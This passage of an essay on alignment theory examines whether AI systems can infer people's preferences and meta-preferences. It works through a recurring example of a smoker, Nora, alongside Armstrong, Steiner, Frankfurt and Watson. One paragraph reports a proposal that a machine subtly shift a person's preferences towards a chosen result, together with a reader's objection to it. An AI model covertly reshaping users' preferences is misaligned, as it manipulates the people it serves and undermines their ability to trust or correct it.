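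The link has to connect a majority's judgement about fictional people to how a chatbot should treat a real user. Participants mostly accepted the outcome even when others had voted a different value wiser than their own, and 89% thought their value's place in the graph was fair. But a user who never took part has not accepted the outcome. If most participants judged caring about one's health wiser than enjoying one's evenings, a chatbot that followed the graph would apply that judgement to Nora without asking her. Klingefjord and colleagues also note that the best values for a chatbot may differ from those for a person in the same situation.

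#### When the answers form during the conversation

Some newer methods do not assume that people have settled values to report. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses a dialogue with a language model to help each user work out how an AI agent should act, on the view that people form preferences in new situations through reflection. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) recommends asking people for a judgement at the time and again after they have seen the consequences. It describes users refining and sometimes reconstructing their preferences.

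This makes the sincerity assumption easier to satisfy, since a user only has to report correctly what she thinks at the end of the dialogue. But the link becomes harder to defend. Suppose a dialogue that begins with Nora's health leads her to disown her liking for cigarettes, while one that begins with her evening routine leads her to embrace it. She could be sincere both times, and a designer would have to decide which dialogue should count. Asking her again later can reveal that her answer has changed, but it can't establish which answer to trust.

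### Norms instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, question whether AI systems should aim to satisfy preferences at all. They criticise four common assumptions:

- People act roughly so as to satisfy their preferences, which a reward or utility function can represent.
- Rational agents maximise expected utility.
- A system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences.
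- A system that serves many people should satisfy their combined preferences.

They argue against these views that people construct preferences from reasons and values, so preferences are not basic. Some values may also be impossible to compare on a single scale, as when someone must choose between a friendship and a career. Expected utility theory does not determine which preferences are acceptable. And if a person's preferences change or conflict, it is unclear what satisfying them would mean.

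These are good objections to using a single reward to represent everything that matters to someone, but replacing rewards with values does not remove the ambiguity. Suppose a function constructs Nora's reward from her values. Like a planner, this function could ignore its input, so any values would fit what she does, including values that cannot be combined into a single score. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves cite Armstrong and Mindermann when they discuss how hard it is to learn people's biases along with their preferences.

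Their positive proposal does more to avoid the problem. They want AI systems to follow norms that suit their social roles, such as assistant, and that everyone with a stake has negotiated and agreed on. An assistant could follow a rule to carry out a user's latest request unless she had asked it in advance to refuse. That rule would determine how to respond when Nora asked for a cigarette, even if nobody knew whether she really wanted one.

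We also would not have to assume that the people who agreed to the rule reported their approvals correctly. Someone who signs a lease has to pay the rent even if she secretly hoped the landlord would turn her down. If agreed norms work the same way, their authority comes from the public act of agreement. This is still a normative assumption, but it does not require us to work out what anyone privately approves of.

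However, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also want the norms to promote mutual benefit and limit harm. If what is good for Nora depends on what she wants or values, her agreement to a rule does not settle whether it benefits her. On the reversed reading, she would sign the same agreement and follow it as faithfully, even though the rule worked against everything she wanted.

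## Does looking inside the person stop the ambiguity from recurring?

Theorem 1 leaves out how Nora's brain produces her behaviour. Someone who could examine her brain might therefore learn whether she means what she says about cigarettes, which no amount of questioning could establish.

Armstrong looks for a definition of preference in people's thoughts. He reasons that if behaviour can never establish a person's preferences, even with a bias towards simple explanations, then the definition has to rest on something else. Economists once held a similar view for other reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, those who reworked the theory of preference in the 1930s still regarded preferences as mental evaluations rather than after-the-fact rationalisations of behaviour.

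### Two programs for Alice

Armstrong and Mindermann use their example of a poker player, Alice, to show what internal evidence could add. Alice has called with a very strong hand, either to win Bob's money or to flatter him by losing.

They write two short programs that Alice might be running. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. Both programs call in this hand, but anyone who read them would conclude that Alice wants money if she is running the first and wants Bob if she is running the second.

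*Figuring out what Alice wants part II* combines the two in a single program. Let h₁ be her chance of winning judged by the cards, h₂ her chance judged by Bob's behaviour, and a the weight she gives to the cards. Her overall estimate is

P = a · h₁ + (1 − a) · h₂.

Suppose h₁ is 0.999 and h₂ is 0.2.

| Weight on the cards | Rule | What Alice does | Natural reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1 | Call if P > 0.5 | Calls | Wants to win and trusts the cards |
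| a = 0 | Call if P > 0.5 | Folds | Wants to win and trusts Bob's behaviour |
| a = 1 | Call if P < 0.5 | Folds | Wants to lose and trusts the cards |
| a = 0 | Call if P < 0.5 | Calls | Wants to lose and trusts Bob's behaviour |

Each action fits two rows with opposite aims. *Poker example not deducing someone's preferences* explains that Alice's action rules out some combinations of beliefs and wants, but doesn't rule out any belief or want on its own. Reading the program reveals both the weight and the rule, so only one row fits.

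An observer who assumed that Alice pursues her aims sensibly could eventually tell these four programs apart by watching other hands. Theorem 1 also allows a harder case, in which two programs agree in every hand. Suppose we change the card program so that it subtracts its estimate from 1, stores the result as "chance of winning", and calls if the stored number is below 50%. It still calls in the same hands. If the stored number is Alice's estimate of her chance of winning, she wants to lose and is always wrong about her cards. If it is her estimate of her chance of losing, she wants to win and judges her cards well. Even if we can see the whole program, we have to know what the stored number means before we can say what she wants.

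### Comparisons as preferences

Armstrong proposes looking inside the mind for partial preferences. People think about situations by building small mental models of them, and within these models they mark some outcomes as better than others. A partial preference is a comparison of this kind between situations that differ in one respect, such as "I wish I were rich rather than poor." Each comparison also has an intensity.

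*Toy model piece 4 partial preferences re-re-visited* restates an early formal definition of a partial preference, in which y stands for what is being compared and z for everything else. Someone prefers y⁺ to y⁻ if the world (y⁺, z) is better than the world (y⁻, z) for every z. For example, y⁺ could be eating a chocolate ice cream and y⁻ getting a painful kick, with everything else in the two worlds the same. Armstrong later revised this definition, but a partial preference still compares situations while holding other things constant.

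He calls the proposal a normative assumption, since we choose to count these comparisons as preferences and nothing compels us to. The proposal therefore avoids Theorem 1 by using evidence that the policy leaves out and by adding a premise about what that evidence means. Without the premise, a complete description of Nora's brain would describe a mechanism but not indicate which part of it was a want.

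Two people who would behave identically in every situation could therefore have different preferences. Armstrong acknowledges that this conflicts with some versions of functionalism, the view that something is a mental state because of the role it plays. Someone who holds such a version would say the two people want the same things, and no brain scan could prove this wrong.

### One type of preference or two

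Nora's wish not to crave cigarettes fits the definition. She imagines two evenings that differ only in whether she has the craving, and marks the evening without it as better. In an exchange with a critic, Armstrong noted that his definition treats preferences and meta-preferences as the same type of thing. They differ only in the kind of model involved, which in Nora's case is a model of herself.

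If this is right, the premise that identifies Nora's first-order preferences also identifies her meta-preferences, so the second level needs no new premise. On the reversed reading, her approvals are the opposite of what she says. If approvals are comparisons in her models of herself, an observer can reject that reading by checking which evening she marks as better. The sincerity assumption becomes the testable claim that her remarks match those comparisons, so her friend would no longer have to guess how likely she was to be sincere.

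However, Armstrong's plan for building a utility function treats meta-preferences as a different type. It adds up preferences about the world according to their weights, and uses meta-preferences to raise or lower those weights. Whether a preference is classed as a meta-preference can therefore change the result, even if the person's brain is exactly the same. Suppose a pill would stop Nora from smoking. Her enjoyment counts 5 against taking it, her health counts 3 in favour, and her dislike of having the craving counts 1 in favour. If we add these up, the pill loses by 5 to 4. If her dislike of the craving instead halves the weight of her enjoyment, the pill wins by 3 to 2.5.

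Armstrong's two statements are compatible if we take the definition to be about finding meta-preferences and the plan to be about using them. Looking inside Nora can then replace the sincerity assumption, but not the linking assumption. Treating all her preferences as one type still requires a link, because adding them up is also a rule for how her wish to lose the craving bears on her other wants. As in the flat version, this rule gives that wish no special authority.

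With two types, the observer also has to decide which type each comparison belongs to. Armstrong's plan also has a category for preferences about one's own identity, such as wanting to understand black holes oneself rather than wanting somebody to understand them. Nora's wish to be someone who doesn't crave cigarettes could belong in that category or among her meta-preferences. So the second level needs at least one premise that the first does not, even if the observer can see every comparison she makes.

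A comparison may also be a bad guide even if we see it clearly. In *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, Steiner warns that following what people say about how to reason about their preferences would often be disastrous.

### What the symbols refer to

Armstrong and Mindermann caution that their reading of Alice's programs is valid only if the variables mean what their names imply. The variables in a brain have no names, so to read a brain this way we would have to work out what its internal symbols stand for, which is the symbol grounding problem.

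*Figuring out what Alice wants part II* raises this problem for h₂. An observer knows only that h₂ depends on how confident Bob looks. If Alice thinks Bob is a skilled bluffer, a low h₂ may mean she expects him to have poor cards. The program in the last row of the table would then be calling in order to win, without any change to its code.

Evidence about how Alice learns could help. If h₂ moves in the right direction whenever Bob shows his cards, it is more reasonable to read it as her chance of winning. It would also help if h₂ rose when Alice's own cards were better. More generally, the post argues that when a system's internal structure is rich enough and relates well to the world, only a few interpretations of its symbols make sense.

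The post's other example is the game Codenames, in which one player gives a one-word clue and a teammate guesses which card it refers to. Bob says "Aquatic" and means "Dolphin", but Alice's internal map of his word associations leads her to "New York", which is on the coast. Each time she learns the right answer, her map gets worse. She could be trying to win with a terrible map, or the map could record which words Bob doesn't associate, in which case she is failing deliberately. According to the post, it is easier to accept that she is trying to win if the map is part of a larger model of Bob that she uses whenever she sees him or thinks about him.

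The same test could apply to Nora, if her remarks about her approvals come from a model of herself that she also uses to plan her day and predict her moods. If her brain uses a single signal to mark both a meal and an evening without the craving as better, an observer who reversed only her approvals would have to give that signal two opposite meanings. This is an advantage over behavioural evidence. But the observer could still reverse the signal everywhere and hold that Nora consistently pursues what she considers worse. To rule this out, we need to assume that the signal that usually guides a person's choices means "better". Few people would reject this, but it is an assumption about her planner.

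An observer who knows what the signal means still has to know what Nora applies it to. Armstrong suggests interpreting a mental symbol through its web of connotations, the other things that usually go with it in a person's experience. On food packaging, for example, "natural" suggests healthy, traditional and non-polluting. For Nora, wanting cigarettes goes with a craving, a cost, a danger to her lungs and her doctor's disapproval. As long as these occur together, it makes little difference which of them her wish is about. It would matter if someone invented a harmless cigarette, or a pill that removed the craving but kept the pleasure. Since Nora has never had to separate them, nothing in her brain may determine which one her wish is about.

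The observer must also decide where each part of the mind begins and ends. Armstrong pictures a mind as three connected parts, for beliefs, preferences and the selection of actions. An observer who relies only on how the parts connect can swap the labels "beliefs" and "preferences". He can also reduce both to channels that only pass information along, so that the part that selects actions does everything, which is the indifferent reading again. If he extends "preferences" to cover almost everything, he gets the greedy reading. To exclude such labellings, Armstrong suggests further assumptions, such as that preferences change more slowly than beliefs. But approvals also change slowly, so that assumption would not separate Nora's preferences from her meta-preferences.

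A commenter argued that the sensible division might also be the simplest. In describing a hockey match, for example, treating each team's aims as a separate part makes it easy to explain what happens when the teams switch ends. Armstrong replied that people find this division simple because they already understand other minds, and that it may not be simple for a machine that doesn't. He agreed that the question was worth investigating empirically. The commenter's argument could extend to approvals, because a single wish to lose the craving might explain why Nora asks for the pill, hides her lighter and avoids smokers at work. That would be good evidence that her brain has a distinct part for approvals, but not that her approvals should decide which of her wants counts.

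### Which thoughts count

Nora makes only a few comparisons at any moment, and most of the time she isn't thinking about cigarettes. *One-step hypothetical preferences* therefore defines preferences partly by what a person would think if something prompted her. A one-step hypothetical is a brief prompt, such as a question from a friend, that leads her to judge a situation. She only has to think, so she has no opportunity to lie.

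To limit how much the questions change her, each prompt has to be the first she would receive within a short period, such as a week. The result is a map from every possible prompt to the model she would use and the judgement J she would make. J(S, S′) is positive if she marks S as better than S′, and its size is the strength of the preference. Nobody could try all these prompts on her, so an AI would have to estimate the map.

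Even a perfect map of someone's brain would contain contradictions. *Simple and composite partial preferences* gives the example of someone considering whether to sacrifice a human life to save a relic. She might think that an object of merely sentimental value is never worth a life, or that something millions have worshipped is easily worth ten. Each thought uses a single model and a single comparison, and different wordings of the question could prompt different thoughts. If Nora's view of her craving depends on whether we first ask about her health or her evening routine, we would find both judgements in her brain but still not know which question to ask.

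A reader of *One-step hypothetical preferences* asked whether such questions reveal preferences or force people to make a choice. The post's answer is that they do a bit of both, and that unfamiliar questions are likely to produce more contradictions than ordinary ones. Many people have rarely considered which wants they approve of, so this is more of a problem for meta-preferences than for, say, preferences about food.

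After choosing a question, the observer must still decide which of Nora's reactions is the meta-preference. She may recall that smoking harms her lungs, which is a belief about smoking rather than a judgement about her wants. She may also imagine her doctor's disapproval. A critic of Armstrong's proposal pointed out that when one person models another, the model includes the other person's judgements. So if Nora's brain marks her craving as bad, that judgement may be part of her model of her doctor, and an observer would need to know whose judgement it is.

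Nora may also feel a flush of embarrassment. Armstrong told the same critic that he didn't see reflexes as embodying values, but that people's attitudes towards their reflexes were valid meta-preferences. If Nora's craving is a reflex, this view rules out in advance that it is one of her wants. Armstrong's later plan is less strict and lets some gut reactions count as subconscious preferences. People instinctively fear fire and are glad they do, while a nervous flier may want to lose the fear of flying. Most people on a fairground ride would not want to be terrified, but they would not want to feel perfectly safe either.

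Finally, she may just be repeating a phrase from a health campaign. Armstrong's definition would help here, because if she says the words without comparing herself with and without the craving, they don't express a meta-preference at that moment. An observer who could see that she made no comparison would recognise scripted speech, which he might never detect from her answers alone. He would still have to ask whether another prompt would lead her to make the comparison.

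Such observations are far beyond ordinary brain scans. *Figuring out what Alice wants part II* suggests that functional MRI, which tracks brain activity, can show to some extent how people process particular concepts. But recognising that Nora is thinking about cigarettes is much easier than recognising that she approves of not wanting them. The critic predicted that most neuroscientists would consider their models and data inadequate for Armstrong's purpose and would not expect this to change within ten years. Armstrong accepted that his references to neuroscience were mostly speculative for now. He hoped the definition would still help designers judge when to distrust simpler methods. For example, relying on what people say is less trustworthy when they have a reason to lie.

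### Found or constructed

Steiner makes the more basic objection that a person's utility function is in the observer's model of her, not in the person. People are collections of atoms, and preferences appear only when someone describes those atoms in less detail. Once an observer has chosen a method and a model, there are no "actual preferences" left to check the result against. A commenter on *One-step hypothetical preferences* similarly doubts that anything in the human mind is a preference.

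In *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, Steiner argues that values appear only in descriptions more abstract than biology and less abstract than population statistics. With enough resources, an AI trained only to predict people would tend towards lower-level descriptions, because these predict better. It might describe Nora's neurons very accurately without using anything like our idea of a want. A reader replied that knowing the lower level sounded helpful, as long as the AI could express Nora's values in those terms.

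The choice of description matters most in unfamiliar situations. Steiner gives the example of someone who wants to be healthy. She might accept becoming a cyborg if "healthy" is the right description of what she wants, but refuse if she wants to preserve her body as described by a list of organs. With present technology, both descriptions might lead to the same choices. The reader objected that although people's brains encode the world differently, a traveller can learn a foreigner's values reasonably well. Steiner answered that people who agree on all everyday cases can still reach very different conclusions about new ones.

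Armstrong replied that this was one reason he spoke of synthesising or constructing a utility function rather than learning one. He thinks it would be dangerous to assume there is a true one to discover, since nobody has an effective method for finding it. His construction starts from a few arbitrary choices, and he hopes that different reasonable choices will all avoid disaster.

If he is right, Nora has no single true utility function, so an observer can't fail by missing it. But the observer can still construct several, and they may imply different answers about whether to give her a cigarette. Armstrong and Steiner agree on this much but differ over the individual comparisons, which Armstrong treats as features of Nora's brain and Steiner takes to exist only under a suitable description.

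Steiner suggests modelling people as they want to be modelled, which again leaves the choice of description to Nora. An observer who describes her as a single agent may find that she wants to be described that way. Another, who describes her as a group of smaller agents, may find that most of them prefer his description. Each observer could meet Steiner's standard, judged by his own description of her, and they could still disagree about what she wants even if both had seen everything that happens in her brain.

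## Do further levels of preference settle the matter?

Two observers who disagree about how to describe Nora could ask her to choose between their descriptions. If her approvals conflict, they could also ask which approval she wants to prevail. Her answers would express a third level of preferences, about her meta-preferences. She may be glad that she wishes to be free of cigarettes, or she may find the wish a burden and want to be rid of it too.

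People often resolve conflicts by stepping back in this way. If someone's moral opinion depends on which of two philosophers she happens to meet first, we could tell her so and show her what each would have persuaded her of. She might then form a new judgement that resolves the conflict. But that judgement might depend on which conversation we described first, and we would need a fourth level to deal with that.

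### What makes a desire one's own

Philosophers met this regress when they asked which of a person's desires are really hers. Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, bases his answer on second-order volitions, his term for wanting a particular desire to move one to act. This is more than wanting to have a desire. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for their drug, to understand them better, without wishing to take it or to let the craving move him.

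Frankfurt compares two addicts who both want to take a drug and also want to refrain. The unwilling addict wants to act on his desire to refrain, although he never does. By siding with that desire, he makes it more truly his own, and he can meaningfully say that the force making him take the drug is not his. The other addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, doesn't care which desire he acts on.

Frankfurt comes close to the linking assumption, since he uses a higher-level preference to identify one of the addict's desires as more his own. But he allows that someone may form second-order volitions capriciously, and he accepts that both desires literally belong to the addict.

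In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) asks where second-order volitions get their authority. They are desires too, so adding them to a conflict is "just to increase the number of contenders". An addict could be as indifferent to which of his second-order volitions wins as the wanton is to which of his cravings wins. If a second-order volition gets its authority from a third-order one, the third-order one needs support from a fourth-order one.

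Frankfurt had anticipated the regress. He thought that only common sense and "a saving fatigue" stop people from forming desires of ever higher orders, but that a decisive commitment can end the series without cutting it off arbitrarily. In his example, a man wants without reservation to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work. If asked whether he wants to want this, he can properly reply that the question doesn't arise, because his commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels. Watson replies that this is still arbitrary, because it just forbids going any higher. The man can decide to stop asking whether he wants to want this, but that doesn't answer the question.

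Watson prefers an account without the higher levels. He thinks people usually begin by asking which course of action is most worth pursuing, not which of their desires should prevail. If Nora judges it best not to smoke, she has a reason to want to act on her desire to refrain. This second-order volition follows from her judgement and adds no authority to it. Watson identifies a person's values with the principles and ends that she would put forward, when calm and not deceiving herself, as defining a good and defensible life. She can reject some of these values, but only from the standpoint of others that she keeps, so she can't reject them all at once.

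This gives Nora a standpoint from which to judge her desires, but it is less helpful to someone trying to find out what her values are. Watson concedes that valuing is hard to distinguish from wanting by behaviour, because to value something is partly to want it. He also notes that a strong desire can temporarily change what a person calls good, and that upbringing can leave someone averse to divorce, and ready to call it wicked, long after she has stopped seeing any reason to stay married. An observer therefore has to decide when Nora is cool-headed and which of her statements are free of self-deception, and both decisions require assumptions about her planner.

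Peeters (2016) recounts in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* that Frankfurt later revised his answer twice. He first conceded that his notion of a decisive commitment had been "terribly obscure", and compared it to checking a sum. Someone adding up a column of figures could keep checking forever, but she can reasonably stop once her results agree and she expects further checks to agree too. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare question whether she needs this confidence, since perhaps a person can identify with a belief while admitting that she might one day reopen the question.

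In 1992 Frankfurt proposed that the regress ends in satisfaction, which he defined as the absence of any tendency to change one's condition. Since satisfaction is an absence and not another desire, it seems to need no endorsement from a higher-order desire. Taylor, in *Identification and Quasi-Desires*, argues that the proposal fails because it still relies on the attitudes a person takes towards her own desires. Peeters objects that the proposal conflicts with Frankfurt's own view of a person as someone who actively takes charge of her will.

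### Authority and evidence

Frankfurt and Watson disagree about why a higher preference should have the authority to decide between lower ones. Nora's friend also faces a regress of evidence. Before he can defer to her third-level preference, he has to find out what it is, and her behaviour is his only evidence.

Solving the problem of authority does not necessarily solve the problem of evidence. Suppose Frankfurt is right that satisfaction ends the regress, and Nora has stopped questioning her wish to be free of cigarettes. She may be satisfied with the wish, tired of the subject, or without hope of changing. Frankfurt says that people can be as conflicted and self-deceived about their second-order desires as about their first-order ones.

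Peeters illustrates such self-deception by adapting an example from Frankfurt. In Frankfurt's version, a man wants to congratulate an acquaintance on an achievement but also feels a spiteful desire to injure him, and he sides with the kinder desire. Peeters makes the two men rivals at school, one of whom has received a higher grade than the other. The one with the lower grade may side with the kinder desire because he wants to look good to other people and to himself, but he would offer the same congratulations whether or not that was his reason.

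The comparison with checking a sum has the same weakness. Checking catches slips, but someone who believes that 7 × 8 is 54 will get the same wrong total every time. Her results never conflict, so by Frankfurt's standard she may stop checking.

The layered version of the formal argument extends to any number of levels. Above Nora's meta-reward, now called M₁, we add M₂, which ranks possible meta-rewards, M₃, which ranks possible versions of M₂, and so on. Each level has its own planner, and we can require each level to rank the one below it highest. The stamp-collecting reading still fits if M₁ ranks the stamp-collecting reward first, M₂ ranks M₁ first, and so on, while every planner ignores its input. The same is true of any other reward, so adding levels doesn't rule any out.

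The reversed reading also extends upwards. It replaced M₁ by M₁′, which scores each reward as M₁ scored its opposite. If we write Y′ for the same change to any meta-reward Y, we can make the substitution inside M₂ as well:

M₂′(Y) = M₂(Y′).

Then M₂′(M₁′) = M₂(M₁), so if M₂ ranks M₁ highest, M₂′ ranks M₁′ highest. We adjust the planner as before and repeat this at every further level. A single instruction can cover all the levels, so the extra length of the description doesn't grow as we add levels. On this reading, Nora approves of her approval of illness, though she says the opposite.

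The regress of evidence could also end while the regress of authority continued. If an observer could read all of Nora's approvals from her mental models, he would know her preferences at every level, but Watson could still ask why a third-level preference should overrule a first-level one.

### A fixed method at the top

Armstrong's plan for building a utility function stops the regress by design. He puts a person's meta-preferences in order and lets each refer only to those below it. A standard method of weighting and adding preferences first combines the meta-preferences at the top. The result can change how the method combines the next level down, and so on until it reaches ordinary preferences about the world. A philosopher might have a high-level preference for giving more weight to higher-order preferences, and the procedure would take this into account at lower levels.

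A higher-level preference doesn't automatically override a lower-level one. Someone's vague desire to live up to a formal standard of behaviour need not overrule her strong love for a particular person, because the weight of each preference still matters.

Armstrong uses the standard method at the top level even if the person's highest preferences reject it, partly so that the procedure always produces an answer. A person may want a simple moral system but feel equally strongly that value is fragile and nobody should simplify it. If each preference could determine how to combine the two, the procedure might never finish. In a 2019 interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong*, he explains that he included many default rules to ensure that it does, and that a person's meta-preferences can override many of them.

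Armstrong also wants to prevent preferences from changing their own weight. "I want a simple moral system" is a simple preference, so it could support itself. "I want complexity in my values" is simple too, so it could undermine itself. Suppose a preference for simplicity has weight w and multiplies the weight of every simple preference, including its own, by 1 + w. If w starts at 1, it grows to 2, 6, then 42, and soon outweighs everything else. If a preference for complexity instead divides the weight of every simple preference by 1 + w, its own weight falls from 1 to 1/2, 1/3, then 1/4, and eventually it hardly counts. In his ordering, each preference acts only on those below it, so neither loop can start.

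Armstrong would let meta-preferences decide more about how they are combined if someone found a method that always reached a result and did not let feedback strengthen some preferences. Until then, the result in close cases can depend on the standard method. Suppose Nora has one strong wish, with a weight of 5, that her considered views should outrank her cravings, and three weaker wishes that they should not, with weights of 2, 1.5 and 1. Adding the weights favours her considered views by 5 to 4.5, but giving each wish one vote favours her cravings by three to one. Nora may have no opinion about which method to use, and if she has one, we need a method to decide how much it counts.

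An observer must also assign each remark to a level. When someone says that she wants a simple moral system, she may be talking about her preferences, about her meta-preferences, or about both. She may even mean both and include the remark itself, but the ordering excludes that case.

The plan does not cover some kinds of self-reference. Armstrong expects that methods for reasoning under logical uncertainty (uncertainty about what follows from what one already knows) can handle preferences that formally contradict themselves. He worries more about people's tendency to reject values because someone has imposed them. If a machine tells Nora "this is what you really prefer", she may well reject the answer, whatever it is.

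One remedy he mentions is to involve her in building the result, so that she doesn't experience it as imposed. He also considers letting the machine subtly shift her preferences towards the result, if we are confident the result is safe. A reader of the plan objected that people who discovered this would trust the machine less. Shifting her preferences would also make her eventual agreement useless as evidence, since the machine would have produced it.

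### Levels that generate the level below

Steiner describes two ways to handle an endless hierarchy of meta-preferences without choosing a top level. In one, each level generates the level below it. Since the same mind produces every level, we can look for a fixed point, which is a set of preferences that the person endorses when she uses it to judge her own preferences. Preferably, using it to judge easy cases would also give roughly the answers people give.

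A person can have more than one fixed point. As an illustration, let x be the share of influence that Nora gives to her considered wishes, with the rest going to her immediate ones. Let f(x) be the share that she would approve of giving them if her present share were x, and suppose that

f(x) = 3x² − 2x³.

If she starts at x = 0.6, she approves of 0.65. Once there, she approves of 0.72, then 0.80, and she ends up close to 1, where her considered wishes decide everything. If she starts at 0.4, she moves to 0.35, 0.28 and 0.20, and ends up close to 0, where her immediate wishes decide everything. The points 0, 0.5 and 1 are all fixed points, but the slightest push away from 0.5 sends her towards 0 or 1. A small difference in how an observer reads her at the start can therefore lead to opposite results, and she would endorse either one once she reached it.

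A set of preferences can also be self-endorsing because it contains very little. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Armstrong says that completely flat or very simple preferences reach this kind of equilibrium easily. For example, if Nora approved of whatever share she already had, every value of x would be a fixed point. The indifferent reading also contains no preference that conflicts with it.

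Armstrong wouldn't be reassured either if everyone arrived at the same fixed point. He sees no reason why a messy brain should lead to a simple equilibrium, and he would conclude from such agreement that the process had thrown away most of what distinguished one mind from another. He prefers an untidy result that keeps more of a person's actual preferences.

Looking for a fixed point also fails to exclude the reversed reading. If a reward R leads to approvals that favour R, the mirrored process leads from −R to approvals that favour −R. Steiner's further condition, that the result should resemble human judgements in easy cases, could exclude the reversed reading if we take those judgements at face value. But then our trust in those judgements excludes it, and the search for a fixed point contributes nothing.

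### Corrections that shrink

Steiner prefers to treat higher levels as patches. An observer starts with a model of what a person wants, then corrects it using that person's meta-preferences. Steiner hopes these corrections will quickly become small. The levels need not resemble one another, so different parts of the model can supply the starting point and the corrections.

Steiner compares this to asking what somebody would do if they were a better person. We already have an idea of what such a change looks like, and we adjust our answer to fit it rather than simulating years of self-improvement. An AI might similarly have one representation of what people want, and a slightly different one of what they would want if they knew more and were more the people they wished to be. He admits that the AI's concepts might differ from ours, and that we may sometimes want to simulate the process of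 reflection more explicitly.

If the corrections do shrink, an observer can bound the effect of all the levels he never looks at. As an illustration, suppose the base reading gives a value of 10 to Nora's being free of cigarettes. The second level can raise or lower this by at most 4, the third by at most 1, the fourth by at most 0.25, and each later level by at most a quarter of the limit before it. Even an endless series of corrections then adds up to at most

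4 + 1 + 0.25 + … = 4 / (1 − 1/4) ≈ 5.33.

| Corrections applied | Largest total change | Result if the base is 10 | Result if the base is −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | −10 |
| One | 4 | 6 to 14 | −14 to −6 |
| Two | 5 | 5 to 15 | −15 to −5 |
| Three | 5.25 | 4.75 to 15.25 | −15.25 to −4.75 |
| All | 5.33 | 4.67 to 15.33 | −15.33 to −4.67 |

Corrections after the third can change the total by at most about 0.08, so an observer can ignore them. If his base reading is right, he knows that Nora wants to be free of cigarettes even if he misreads every correction. But if he starts from the reversed reading, the base is −10, and even the most favourable corrections only raise the total to −4.67. He will then conclude that she doesn't want to be free of cigarettes, however carefully he listens to her higher-level views.

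Larger corrections could repair a wrong base, but they could also make a correct one wrong. If the first correction could be as large as 8 and each limit were half the one before, the corrections could add up to 16. A base of −10 could then end anywhere between −26 and 6, and a base of 10 anywhere between −6 and 26, so either could change sign. The observer would have to know which corrections to believe, and the ambiguity at the higher levels would matter again.

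People's corrections may not shrink at all. Armstrong mentions the meta-preference "if a long theory sounds convincing to me, I want to believe it". For someone with this preference, one persuasive theory could change more than any of her specific wishes about her own character could. He suggests that the preference might largely cancel itself out, because many incompatible theories can sound convincing. But someone who had heard only one of them could still change her life completely. Designers could cap each correction, but they would then be choosing how far a person's higher-level views can change the outcome.

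Abram Demski's *Learning Normativity* (2020) allows feedback to be uncertain at every level. Feedback from several levels can then be more informative than feedback from one. Suppose Nora's friend initially thinks she is equally likely to like or dislike smoking, and that her remarks at each level are 80% likely to indicate correctly which is true. If her remarks at three levels all suggest that she dislikes it, and any mistakes are independent, the odds that she does are 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1.

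Her mistakes are unlikely to be independent, though, because she uses the same habits of speech and the same picture of herself at every level. If she either reports all three levels correctly or reverses all three, he learns no more from all three remarks than from one, and the odds are 4 to 1. The 80% figure is also an assumption about her planner. If he assumed 20% instead, the same three remarks would convince him that she likes smoking.

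### How many levels people have

These proposals may allow for more levels than people possess. In an online discussion of inconsistent values, one participant asked why we couldn't keep appealing to higher-order preferences whenever lower ones conflicted. Another doubted that most people have more than two levels. A third had noticed that when people discover a tension between their values, such as between concern about global warming and opposition to nuclear power, they mostly seem to go by feelings and social pressures, and seldom seem to consult a principle for resolving such tensions.

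A series of reasons is not the same as a series of meta-preferences. Nora may want to stop smoking to stay healthy, and want to stay healthy to see her grandchildren grow up, without having any view about her own wants. One participant doubted that people have more than two levels of preference, and someone objected that we can keep asking ourselves why we want something and go back through dozens of layers. The participant accepted that reasons can go back a long way, but explained that the doubt was about preferences that people can put into words and that explain their lower-level ones.

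If people have only two levels of preference, one could model both and stop there. Steiner rejects one version of this, in which a machine copies only the levels that people can compute, because he doesn't think that learning a person's values should mean imitating her perfectly. Having only two levels would spare an observer the infinite regress, but only because the observer had run out of evidence. The ambiguity at the second level would be no smaller.

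He could look for more evidence by asking Nora whether she is glad she wishes to be free of cigarettes. If she had never considered this, she might form a view only as she answered. If she shrugged, Frankfurt could take it to mean that she is satisfied with her wish and has no inclination to change it. Watson could suspect that she is a wanton one level up, who doesn't care which of her wishes about herself wins.

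## Is an assumption about meta-preferences better than one about preferences?

However many levels an observer considers, he has to assume something about how Nora's words express her approvals and what those approvals determine. If he ignored her approvals, he would have to make assumptions about her wants and biases directly. Since he has to make assumptions either way, it matters which kind is more likely to be right and which does less damage when wrong.

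### One large assumption or many small ones

Suppose Nora has 12 habits, each of which could be a taste or a mistake. For example, she smokes after dinner, offers more for chocolate after hearing a high number, and puts off ringing her brother. The habits can be divided into tastes and mistakes in 2¹² = 4,096 ways. A programmer could choose one of these divisions by making a separate assumption about each habit. Or he could assume that Nora knows which of her habits are mistakes, and ask her about all 12.

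The second approach replaces 12 assumptions with one assumption and 12 observations. If Nora develops a 13th habit, the programmer can ask her about it without assuming anything new. Nora could supply much of the detail about biases that, in Armstrong and Mindermann's view, makes a sensible reading complicated.

But if the single assumption is wrong, it can be wrong about every habit. Suppose each of the 12 separate assumptions independently has a 90% chance of being right. Suppose also that Nora has a 90% chance of judging all her habits correctly and a 10% chance of getting every one the wrong way round.

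| | 12 separate assumptions | One assumption about Nora's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of habits misjudged | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Chance of judging all 12 correctly | 28% | 90% |
| Chance of misjudging more than half | About 1 in 20,000 | 10% |

The programmer can expect the same number of errors either way. The single assumption is better if even one error would be a disaster for Nora, while separate assumptions are better if she could tolerate a few errors but not many. The difference would be smaller in practice, for two reasons. Nora is probably right about some habits and wrong about others, and a programmer who overestimates how rational people are will make the same mistake about several habits at once.

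### How much error a method can tolerate

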